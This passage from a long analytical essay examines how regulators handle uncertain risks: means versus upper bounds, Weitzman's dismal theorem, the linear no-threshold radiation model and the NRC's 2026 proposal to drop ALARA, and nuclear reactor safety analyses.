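Finkel's committee couldn't agree on what to tell officials when one theory implies no risk and another implies a high one, but it agreed that assessors shouldn't report only the average. Finkel criticized EPA for trying to "split the difference" between two theories about dioxin. If the agency thought its estimate was probably too high, he wrote in the National Academies appendix, it could have kept the estimate and loosened the standard. The average also hides whether more research could help. A chemical that may be either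 harmless or dangerous can have the same mean risk as one with a known risk of 1 in 20,000, but research might show that the first is harmless. Officials should therefore see the possibilities and their probabilities as well as the mean, as Nichols and Zeckhauser had asked.

An industry group had compared EPA's estimates to exaggerated forecasts of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. In reply, Finkel used the example of a traveler who may face a 20-minute line at the airport to show how a mean can mislead. If the chance of a line is 50%, the mean wait is 10 minutes, and a traveler who allows 10 minutes will miss her plane half the time. The mean would suit her only if being early and being late were equally bad for her, for example because she had bet on arriving close to the departure time.

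But an upper bound alone isn't enough for her either, because she also needs to know how likely a line is. Allowing the full 20 minutes wastes that time whenever there is no line. If there is a 50 percent chance of a line, allowing the extra time is worth it as long as missing the plane is worse than 20 minutes of waiting. If the chance is only 10 percent, missing the plane has to be worse than three hours of waiting.

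The mean wait is a poor guide for the traveler in Finkel's example because her loss jumps when she is a minute too late. The expected number of cancers instead rises in proportion to the risk, doubling if each person's risk doubles, so the mean risk gives the right average. Finkel's example fits reference doses better, because a body that can tolerate a chemical up to some threshold is like a traveler with a deadline. An official who set a limit at the mean of the plausible thresholds would often set it too high.

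Finkel also claimed that the public prefers to be "better safe than sorry", and survey evidence supports him. Viscusi and colleagues asked 812 adults whether they would pay various amounts to remove atrazine, a weed killer, from their drinking water. They estimated that people who thought it endangered them would pay $229 a year, people who weren't sure would pay $168, and people who thought it didn't would still pay $83. At the value the US usually places on preventing a death, the overall average of $147 would be justified if atrazine killed about 4,800 Americans a year, nearly as many as die from injuries at work. Viscusi and colleagues consider this an overreaction that governments shouldn't follow. A government that wanted to respect the preference could do so by spending more on uncertain risks, without overstating them.

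### Many deaths at once

Uncertainty about A and B may matter to a society even though it doesn't matter to an individual. If 100,000 people are exposed for a year, A will cause about 10 cancers, while B has a 5 percent chance of causing 100 and a 95 percent chance of causing none. (Nichols and Zeckhauser put the population at a million, but their cancer counts fit 100,000.) B would cause five on average, but some people would choose A because its worst case is smaller.

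Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that people make this argument most often about nuclear power, on the grounds that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They were "extremely skeptical". Some observers had suggested that the loss rises with the square of the number killed, which would make an accident that kills 1,000 people as bad as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that even if people do feel this way, that is no reason to inflate the estimate of risk.

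The square rule shows how an official can allow for such feelings in the decision. If the official squares the total number of cancers from each chemical, A's 10 cancers count as 100. B's 100 cancers count as 10,000, and multiplying by their 5 percent probability gives 500. B is now five times as bad as A, though nobody has exaggerated its probability. An official who had received only the means, 10 cancers for A and five for B, couldn't have done this calculation. Nichols and Zeckhauser were right to keep aversion to catastrophe out of the estimate, but an official who has that aversion needs more than the mean.

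Their doubts about large accidents are also less convincing for much larger disasters. They were writing mainly about carcinogens, whose victims are scattered. One EPA study attributed fewer than 2,000 cancers a year to several dozen airborne substances, out of 850,000 nationwide. A society can recover from an accident that kills 1,000 people, but it may not recover from one that destroys its farms, hospitals and government. Survivors of such a disaster would face dangers that scattered deaths don't create.

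### Irreversible harm

Irreversible harm does not always call for an upper bound, because an uncertain risk can be safer than a known one with the same mean. Viscusi and colleagues give an example in which failure is fatal. One option has a known 50 percent chance of success in each of two periods. The other has the same unknown chance of success in both periods, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so its mean is also 50 percent. The chance of surviving both periods is 25 percent with the known option and 33 percent with the uncertain one. Surviving the first period is evidence that the uncertain option is safer than average, which raises its estimated chance of success in the second to 67 percent.

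The same thing happens with smaller risks over longer periods. A society that faces a known 1 percent risk of destruction every year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, the mean is still 1 percent in the first year, but the chance of lasting a century is 57 percent. Irreversibility therefore doesn't justify treating an uncertain risk as worse than a known risk with the same mean. But this example assumes that people know the mean, and they often disagree about it.

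Irreversibility can also favor caution, but whether doing less or doing more is the cautious choice depends on which decision is harder to reverse. Viscusi and colleagues accept that it can be sensible to delay building on wild land whose future value is uncertain, because people can build later but can't restore the land. But they point out that it can also be sensible to make a bridge over a highway larger than necessary, because widening the road underneath would be expensive later.

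### Means that depend on the worst case

A mean is useful only if assessors can calculate it. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that for some catastrophes the mean may have no finite value. Most data come from ordinary events, so assessors can learn little from them about how quickly probabilities fall as events become more extreme. If scientists know how spread out a bell curve is, they can treat very extreme outcomes as negligible. But when they have to estimate the spread from limited data, they must allow for the possibility that it is much larger than it looks, which gives the curve fatter tails.

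In Weitzman's model, the harm from extreme outcomes grows faster than their probability shrinks. As a result, however much data people collect, there is no limit to how much consumption they should give up now to guarantee a little more in the future. He called this the dismal theorem.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely. The first four losses add $100 million, $200 million, $400 million and $800 million to the mean, and the additions keep doubling, so the mean depends entirely on the largest loss the assessor includes. If each tenfold larger loss were twenty times less likely, the additions would halve each time and the mean would never exceed $200 million.

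Weitzman could make the answer finite by limiting how bad a catastrophe could be, but the answer then depended on the limit. He calculated that if people value the survival of civilization at 1,000 times their consumption, they should give up 83 percent of that consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of losing civilization. If they value it at 100 times their consumption, roughly how they value their own lives, they should give up 33 percent, and nobody knows which value is right.

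When a danger includes unlikely but extreme outcomes, an upper bound can be less protective than the mean. Weitzman's "unbelievably crude" guesses were a 5 percent chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. Decision-makers given only the 95th percentile would see 10°C, with no indication of how much worse the warming could be.

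The economist William Nordhaus argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, people would have to pay however unlikely it was to hit, even if the chance were one in 100 billion billion. Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. More severe collapses were enough rarer than milder ones that the mean would be infinite only if people's aversion to risk were about 4 or more on economists' usual scale, while Weitzman had used 2.

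Nordhaus's asteroid objection is more convincing than his data. A collapsing country can trade with its neighbors and receive aid, but the whole world can't, and 57 years without a global collapse is weak evidence of how likely one is. But if we accept his objection and put a limit on the loss, the answer again depends on the limit. Weitzman later described the theorem as a theoretical result, useful mainly as a "warning flag" to take extreme damage seriously. The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in political decisions.

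Weitzman and Nordhaus both thought extreme outcomes might matter for dangers other than climate change. Weitzman listed pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among these dangers, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither estimated those risks. Weitzman wanted people to judge each danger separately. He worried less about asteroids, for example, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to estimate the probability of an impact fairly well.

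Nordhaus offered a way to test how much the extremes matter. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and decide to ban buildings within 100 meters of a fault. They can repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1 percent, then 0.01 percent, and so on. If the best distance stays near 100 meters, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters, their answer depends on the cutoff, and they should tell whoever has to approve the ban. They should also check whether the ban would reduce the damage from the worst earthquakes, because harm that no available policy can prevent doesn't help anyone choose between policies.

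## Radiation limits and the dispute over the linear no-threshold model

Radiation regulators also have to make rules about risks too small to observe. Most use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is harmless. EPA assumes a similar linear relationship by default for chemicals that cause cancer, but scientists have much better human data on radiation. In the United States, the model has also supported a second precaution called ALARA, which requires licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed keeping the model and dropping ALARA.

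### Where the straight line comes from

The gray measures how much radiation energy the body absorbs, and the rem also allows for how harmful each kind of radiation is. For the penetrating radiation that matters most here, 1 milligray (mGy) is about 100 millirem (mrem). A flight across the United States gives a passenger about 3.5 mrem, and the average American receives about 620 mrem a year from natural and human-made sources, according to Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

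The line comes mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received a high dose in an instant. Above about 100 mGy (10,000 mrem), their death rate from solid cancers, meaning cancers other than blood cancers such as leukemia, rises in proportion to dose. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule quotes this account from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that recommends safety standards. To estimate the risk from smaller doses, scientists extend the line to zero.

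Low doses are hard to study because cancer is so common. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, and by a widely accepted estimate each rem, or 1,000 mrem, adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. Suppose researchers could follow an exposed group and an otherwise identical unexposed group until everyone had died. With the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 20 percent chance of a miss, they would need groups of roughly these sizes:

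| Dose | Risk of dying from cancer, according to the line | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 mrem | 25% | 1,100 |
| 10,000 mrem | 20.5% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 mrem | 20.05% | 10 million |

Each time the dose falls tenfold, a study needs about a hundred times as many people to detect the predicted effect. The groups compared are also never identical, and at 1,000 mrem a slight difference in smoking habits could hide the effect or be mistaken for it.

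Cell biology hasn't settled the question. Cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses, which suggests that the line overstates the risk. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could do no harm. The agency also cites a 2020 analysis, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1,000 mrem, a fifth of the annual limit for US nuclear workers.

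Many assessors make the line less steep at low doses because they think small or slow exposures do less harm per unit of dose. Dividing the slope by two, for example, halves the estimated risk but does not introduce a threshold.

### Best estimate, precaution or convenience

People defend the linear no-threshold model as the best estimate of the risk, as a deliberately protective assumption, or as a convenient rule for regulators. They often fail to distinguish these claims, although evidence against one does not always weaken the others.

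A National Research Council committee came closest to calling the linear no-threshold model a best estimate. In its 2006 report, BEIR VII, the committee judged that the evidence was consistent with a straight line and no threshold, and on balance favored risk being simply proportional to dose at low doses. If this is right, using the model adds no caution, and an official who adjusts its risk estimate downward is understating the risk.

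The ICRP has tended to present the model as protective. In 1977 it described proportionality between dose and risk as a deliberately cautious assumption and warned that the actual risk at low doses might be lower. In 2007 it wrote that studies of people give the model "considerable, although not decisive, support". On its web page about a study of nuclear workers, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission similarly calls the model "a conservative approach" to uncertainty about low doses.

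The linear model is convenient because only the total dose matters. Regulators can add up doses from different years and sources, and can treat 1,000 mrem to one person the same as 10 mrem to each of a hundred people. With a threshold, they would need to know how much radiation each person had already received. Critics who think the model is wrong at low doses reject the other two defenses, which leaves convenience as its main attraction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also defends the model partly on practical grounds, arguing that no alternative is ready for use in regulation.

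Some critics believe that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. But even *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes most studies of low-level radiation and cancer or lifespan as anecdotal. For example, people in Misasa, a Japanese spa area famous for its radon, had low cancer death rates, but a later study found no difference between residents with high and low radon levels in their homes.

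The linear model could also underestimate the risk at low doses, as it did for vinyl chloride, if the effect of radiation levels off at high doses. People who call the model protective are assuming that the effect doesn't level off.

### The study of nuclear workers

*Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023), part of the INWORKS project, tested the linear no-threshold model on 309,932 nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The workers wore badges that measured their exposure, and the researchers tracked them for an average of 35 years. The average total dose was 17.7 mGy, or about 1,770 mrem, though some workers received several hundred milligrays. By the end of the study, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

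The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52 percent per gray. For a worker with the average dose, that is an increase of about 0.9 percent, enough to raise a 20 percent risk to about 20.2 percent. The researchers then repeated the calculation using only the lower doses:

| Total doses included | Increase in death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
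| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

A straight line fitted the full data reasonably well, but the slope below 100 mGy was about twice the overall slope. If that difference is real, a line through all the doses understates the risk from small ones. However, the confidence intervals overlap. The interval for doses below 20 mGy includes both a benefit and a large harm, so the study can't show what happens in that range. Someone who received the US public limit of 100 mrem every year would take 20 years to accumulate 20 mGy.

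The study also casts doubt on the practice of assuming that slow exposures carry less risk per unit of dose. Among male atomic bomb survivors who were between 20 and 60 when exposed, the death rate from solid cancers rose by 32 percent per gray. The figure for nuclear workers is statistically compatible with this, and Richardson and colleagues found no sign that slow exposure did less harm per unit of dose.

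The researchers had no smoking records, so they checked for the effects of smoking indirectly. Leaving out lung cancer reduced the slope only from 52 to 46 percent per gray. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which is strongly linked to smoking, showed little relation to radiation dose.

Another criticism is that the study counted only radiation from outside the body. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says the study may therefore overestimate the risk, since some workers also inhaled or swallowed radioactive material. If internal exposure had inflated the estimate, the slope should have been shallower among workers with no record of internal contamination or of monitoring for it, but it was steeper, at 82 percent per gray.

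The difference between early and later workers is harder to explain. The death rate rose by 20 percent per gray among people hired before 1958, but by 122 percent among those hired later. British government guidance from April 2026, *INWORKS2*, suggests that early dose measurements were less reliable, and that only the healthier workers stayed long enough to build up large doses. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (Daniels, Bertke and colleagues, 2024) found that longer follow-up of the early workers didn't fully account for the gap. If inaccurate measurements explain it, the higher figure is more trustworthy, and the linear model may well underestimate the risk. If the two groups differed in some other way, it is unclear which figure applies to other people.

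The British guidance seems right that it would be premature to abandon the linear no-threshold model. INWORKS makes a threshold above 50 mGy unlikely and gives some reason to doubt that the model is protective, but it can't rule out a threshold at the much lower doses that the public receives from nuclear plants.

### Petitions, an executive order and a proposed rule

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission last made major changes to its radiation standards, in 1991, it adopted the linear model as a matter of policy because it saw no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 2015 it received three petitions to stop relying on the model. The petitioners argued that low doses are beneficial and asked the agency to abolish ALARA, double the annual limit for workers from 5,000 to 10,000 mrem, and raise the public limit from 100 mrem to match. They also asked it to end the lower limits for children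 and pregnant women.

The agency denied the petitions in 2021. It found no compelling evidence for hormesis and noted that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported it as a basis for regulation. To commenters who complained that ALARA was too expensive, the agency replied that the rule required licensees to take reasonable measures, not to reduce doses to the absolute minimum.

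In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. In it he called the linear model "flawed" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026) and wrote that the model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, 2026). The order directed the NRC to reconsider both and to consider fixed limits instead.

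One of Trump's complaints was that nuclear plants must protect people against radiation below natural levels. The comparison shows that the disputed risks are small beside one people already live with, but not that the extra radiation is harmless, because natural radiation may cause cancer too. The EPA once put the lifetime risk of fatal cancer from natural sources, including radon, at about 1 in 100.

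In its proposed rule, published in July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear model and concluded that scientists don't know enough to set a dose below which radiation can't cause cancer. But it proposed removing ALARA from its regulations, partly to address "unnecessary conservatism". A "graded approach", in which specified doses trigger specified precautions, would replace it. For example, employers must already train workers who may receive more than 100 mrem a year and individually monitor those who may receive more than 500.

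The public limit would stay at 100 mrem a year, although licensees could apply for exceptions. Under the planned guidance, a licensee wouldn't have to consider reducing a projected public dose of less than 25 mrem a year. For a dose of 25 mrem or more, the licensee could compare the cost of a further reduction with the benefit, which the agency values at $5,200 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a total dose of 1,000 mrem, such as 100 mrem to each of ten people. A separate constraint on radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year.

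Someone who received 100 mrem every year for 70 years would have a total dose of 7 rem. According to the agency, this would raise their lifetime risk of dying from cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. At 25 mrem a year, the risk would be about 20.09 percent. The agency expects its changes to save the industry $9.53 million a year and regulators almost $1 million.

The agency had not issued a final rule by mid-November 2026. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the agency's rulemaking, listed December 31 as the planned date. In September it listed February 17, 2027 instead.

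### Arguments over dropping ALARA

Supporters of the change argue that ALARA stopped being reasonable in practice. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that "people just drove doses as low as possible". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that companies differ widely in how much they will pay to avoid a given dose, and that their benchmarks are generally far above the commission's own value. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, called ALARA a "moving target" in ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026).

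The agency also argues that excessive caution, by discouraging nuclear power, may harm society more than the radiation would. Supporters don't expect doses to rise much. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said companies would keep looking for ways to reduce them. Companies have a financial reason to do so, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

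Critics doubt that doses will stay low without pressure from regulators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC reaffirmed the linear model while abandoning the protection based on it. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said the proposal would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

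David Richardson, who led the INWORKS study, was concerned about workers. He told Pappas that, under the linear model, a worker who received the 5,000 mrem limit every year of a career would have a lifetime cancer risk 20 percentage points higher. US workplace safety officials consider one death per 1,000 workers significant. The limit is not new, but few workers come close to it. The average INWORKS worker's total dose was about a third of one year's limit. The proposal would also let workers receive up to twice the limit in one year if their five-year average stayed within it.

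Some specialists agree with parts of both cases. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she favored a graded approach but didn't see how the agency could allow doses above the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people had consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but he thought some of the agency's statements about caution in the linear model went beyond what the ICRP and its American counterpart say. He also called the savings "quite small" and said they could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses.

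By the agency's own figures, the change would save about $10.5 million a year, which is worth about 2,000 person-rem at $5,200 per person-rem. According to the linear model, that much radiation causes about one cancer death. The savings would therefore outweigh the harm if the change caused fewer than about one extra cancer death a year, for example if 100,000 people each received less than 20 mrem more. This rough comparison leaves out benefits that the agency couldn't quantify and, supporters would add, any reactors that companies build sooner. The case for the change depends heavily on how companies would behave without ALARA, and the shape of the dose-response line doesn't determine that.

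### Caution in the estimate and caution in the rule

A regulator can be cautious when it estimates a risk, by assuming that small doses cause cancer when the evidence is unclear, or when it writes the rule, by requiring companies to reduce doses that are already below the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the linear estimate but proposed removing much of the caution in the rule.

This isn't necessarily inconsistent, although the Union of Concerned Scientists treats it as such. The linear model predicts how many cancers a reduction in dose would prevent, but officials still have to decide how much to spend preventing them. An official can accept that 25 mrem a year carries a small risk and conclude that reducing the dose further would cost too much. Another might think a threshold is likely but keep ALARA in case that is wrong.

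But the 25 mrem cutoff doesn't follow from the model. If risk is proportional to dose, avoiding a person-rem is worth the same $5,200 whether people are receiving 90 mrem a year or 10. Suppose a plant exposes 10,000 people to 20 mrem a year each, or 200 person-rem in total, and a filter costing $100,000 a year would halve that. The filter would pass a cost-benefit test, because the avoided dose would be worth $520,000 a year, but under the planned guidance the plant's operator wouldn't have to consider it.

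One of the agency's reasons for the cutoff is that licensees calculate public doses cautiously. For releases from a power plant, they assume a hypothetical person whose diet and time spent nearby give the highest exposure. Real people almost always receive less, so it is reasonable for the rule to account for the difference, much as EPA did in its decision on formaldehyde from factories.

The agency's other reason for the higher constraint on releases is less convincing. It argued that the linear model may overstate the risk at low doses because cells adapt to radiation. That justifies a looser rule only if the model does overstate the risk. If the model is instead the best estimate, as the BEIR VII committee's judgment suggests, it includes no extra caution to offset. If the steeper slopes in INWORKS are right, the model understates the risk. The agency itself acknowledges that the exact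 degree of conservatism in radiation standards is uncertain, so it has no firm basis for deciding how much to relax the rule.

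## Reactor and waste-repository analyses in which the safe direction was unclear

In the debate over low doses of radiation, both sides know which assumption is cautious, because a steeper dose-response line always predicts more cancers. The cautious assumption is harder to identify for reactors and underground waste repositories because their parts affect one another. A value that looks cautious for one part can make the whole system look safer than it is.

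In a bounding calculation, engineers set every input unfavorably, so that the answer should be worse than anything that could happen. In a realistic calculation with stated uncertainty, they use the most accurate models and values they have and estimate how far off the answer might be. A bounding calculation is easier to check, and if its answer is acceptable, engineers don't need a more accurate one. But it doesn't show how large the safety margin is, and it works only if engineers know which direction is unfavorable for every input.

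### Emergency core cooling

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, the cooling water escapes. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and an emergency system has to pump in more water before the fuel's metal cladding overheats. Nobody can break a pipe in a working power plant to test whether the system would work in time, so regulators rely on calculations.

In tests on a small mock-up in Idaho around 1970, steam swept most of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, issued interim rules and held public hearings on them in 1972 and 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics questioned government and industry experts for months, and some of the commission's own researchers shared the critics' doubts.

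The final rules of January 1974 limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F, 100 degrees below the interim limit. Appendix K to the rules required companies to use pessimistic inputs, including 20 percent more decay heat than the standard estimate. Companies also had to assume that the reactor was running 2 percent above its licensed power, a requirement that Travers (1999) later proposed changing in *Proposed Rule*. Together, these assumptions gave the emergency system about 22 percent more heat to remove (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.22).

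By 1988, experiments had shown that the cladding would stay much cooler in an accident than Appendix K predicted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, announced an amendment in the Federal Register (1988), calling the excess caution "very large" without giving a figure in degrees.

The agency's response to a mistake in its rules suggests how large the safety margin was. Appendix K included an approved formula for how quickly hot cladding loses heat, and researchers found that it underestimated the fuel's temperature under some conditions. The agency let companies that already used the formula continue, because the rest of their calculations were cautious enough to cover the error. A company would lose this permission if it made changes that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

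The amendment lets companies use a realistic model instead of Appendix K. They must compare the model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show a high probability that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F. The agency accepts the 95th percentile for this purpose. For example, if a model's best estimate were 1,700°F and its 95th percentile 1,950°F, the plant would meet the limit by 250 degrees.

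Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had also considered allowing realistic models but lowering the 2,200°F limit to cover the models' uncertainty. That would have given every plant the same margin, however good its model was. Under the rule the agency chose, a company with a poorer model needs a larger margin, so it has a reason to improve the model.

One commenter objected that the amendment was only meant to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The agency replied that large conservatisms had been appropriate in 1974, when engineers knew much less, but that keeping them could divert resources from other safety work. It estimated that a plant able to raise its power by 5 percent would save between $18 million and $127 million. It conceded that some plants might end up with smaller emergency systems, but thought a large pipe break so improbable that the choice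 of method hardly affected the risk to the public. If so, the extra caution in Appendix K had done little to make the public safer.

Companies also asked to report only those errors that had made their results too optimistic. The agency refused, because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. The agency also adds up the sizes of the errors, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If correcting one mistake raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and correcting another lowers it by 30°F, the company must report a total of 70°F within 30 days, even though the net change is only 10°F.

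### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The core-cooling rules require analysts to assume that a pipe has broken, regardless of how likely that is. A 1957 government study had likewise estimated an upper bound on the consequences of a large reactor accident, whose probability experts then thought no one could estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to estimate both the consequences and the probability.

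Rasmussen's team used event trees, which start from a failure such as a broken pipe and trace what could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failed system and trace what could have caused it. The team assigned a probability to each component failure and human error, then combined them to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The operating record was too short to confirm this number. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. But if each reactor had a 1 in 100 chance of melting down each year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time. The record was therefore barely consistent with a risk 200 times the study's estimate.

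The agency asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had used cautious inputs from regulatory practice and had given operators little credit for improvising, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Both choices tended to overstate the risk. But the team had also dealt poorly with common cause failures, in which one event disables several backups, and it might have missed some kinds of accident.

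Common cause failures can dominate the estimated chance of an accident. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flood has disabled both, the total chance of losing both is about 100 times higher.

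Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were too narrow but couldn't say by how much. Science Applications, Inc., an industry contractor, replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low. It still thought the error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13.

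Error bounds that are too narrow can make the mean of a skewed risk too low, because the mean rises with the uncertainty. Suppose a meltdown's annual probability is lognormal, with a median of 1 in 20,000. If the 95th percentile is five times the median, the mean is about 1 in 12,000, but if it is 50 times the median, the mean is about 1 in 1,200. An overconfident analyst can therefore understate the expected harm tenfold even if none of their best estimates is optimistic.

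In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, an antinuclear group. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's ranking of dangers was useful despite its unreliable overall estimate, because it had identified small leaks and human errors as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the agency's priorities didn't reflect this.

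### Two estimates of a severe accident

Consequence estimates have changed even more than probabilities. A 1982 study for the agency, meant to help decide where to put reactors, included a very severe accident in which every safety system fails and the containment, the strong building around the reactor, fails after an hour and a half. Thirty years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* used detailed simulations of two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The draft of January 2012 compares the results, including scenarios in which operators fail to prevent the core from melting:

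| | 1982 study, severe release | 2012 draft, unmitigated scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths, Peach Bottom | 92 | 0 |
| Early deaths, Surry | 45 | Essentially 0 |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 45% | Mostly 0.5–2%, highest 16% |
| Share of the core's cesium released | 67% | Mostly 0.5–2% |
| Release begins after | 1.5 hours | 3.5 to 45 hours |

Early deaths are those that high doses cause within weeks or months. They almost disappear in the newer analysis because less radioactive material escapes and most people have time to leave before it does.

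The estimates of later cancers are closer together. Schaperow (2011), one of the agency's analysts, circulated a draft comparison for Peach Bottom that reconstructed the 1982 calculation. If the accident happened, someone living within 10 miles would have about a 1 in 130 chance of dying from a resulting cancer under the old assumptions, and about 1 in 6,700 under the new ones. That difference is about 50-fold, but it is only sixfold for everyone within 50 miles. The reconstructed risks seemed to be about double what they should have been, so the real differences may be 25-fold and threefold.

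The 2012 study was more cautious than the 1982 study about cancer risk. It assumed about 2.7 times as many cancers for the same dose, which partly offset the effect of its smaller releases. It left out contaminated food, which the reconstruction included. Calling the 1982 study conservative and the 2012 study realistic therefore fits their overall results but not all of their inputs.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident* argued in 2011, based on an earlier draft of the new study, that a threefold difference within 50 miles was too small to matter given the uncertainties, and that the new study confirmed the old one. That criticism is fair for claims about cancer across the wider region, but the disappearance of early deaths is a much larger change. The new study generally left out accidents with an estimated probability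 below 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 10 million if they would quickly breach or bypass the containment, so it describes the more likely severe accidents and isn't an upper bound on all of them.

### Why the regulator compares means

A realistic analysis gives a range, so the regulator must choose which number in the range to compare with its criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes companies propose to their plants, uses the mean. The agency will usually consider a change that would raise the chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million per reactor per year. If the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the company must also show that the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000. The agency would not normally consider a larger increase.

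The guide uses means because they fit the way the agency developed these criteria. The criteria follow from safety goals that the agency adopted in 1986 and decided to apply using mean estimates. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) staff paper on an early version of the criteria says that companies should compare them with means. Comparing them with a different statistic would change how strict they are. Suppose a company wants to test some valves less often, and the mean increase in risk is 0.8 in a million but the 95th percentile is 3 in a million. The change would meet the first criterion if the agency used the mean but not the 95th percentile. The agency could defend a limit on the 95th percentile, but it would have to set that limit at a different level.

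Means are also easier to combine. An analyst can add the mean risks from fires, floods and broken pipes to get the mean total risk, but adding their 95th percentiles would generally overstate the 95th percentile of the total.

The mean covers only the uncertainties analysts included in the model. The guide therefore asks companies to try other reasonable assumptions, especially ones that would make the change unacceptable, and to consider what the model leaves out. It also requires several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, whatever the calculated risk.

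*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the guide to support the claim that nuclear regulators "do not judge safety by expected outcomes". This is only partly right, because the guide's numerical test compares expected values with fixed criteria, although regulators don't judge safety by expected outcomes alone.

### Assumptions whose safe direction reverses

An assumption that is pessimistic about one part of a system can be optimistic about the whole. In one scenario from the 2012 analysis of Surry, hot gas bursts a tube in a steam generator and opens a path for radioactive material to escape without passing through the containment. Analysts used to expect a large, early release from this accident. In the new simulation, a larger pipe inside the containment failed soon after the tube, and most of the material flowed into the containment and stayed there.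 An analyst who assumed that this pipe was weak would therefore be pessimistic about the pipe but optimistic about the harm to people living nearby.

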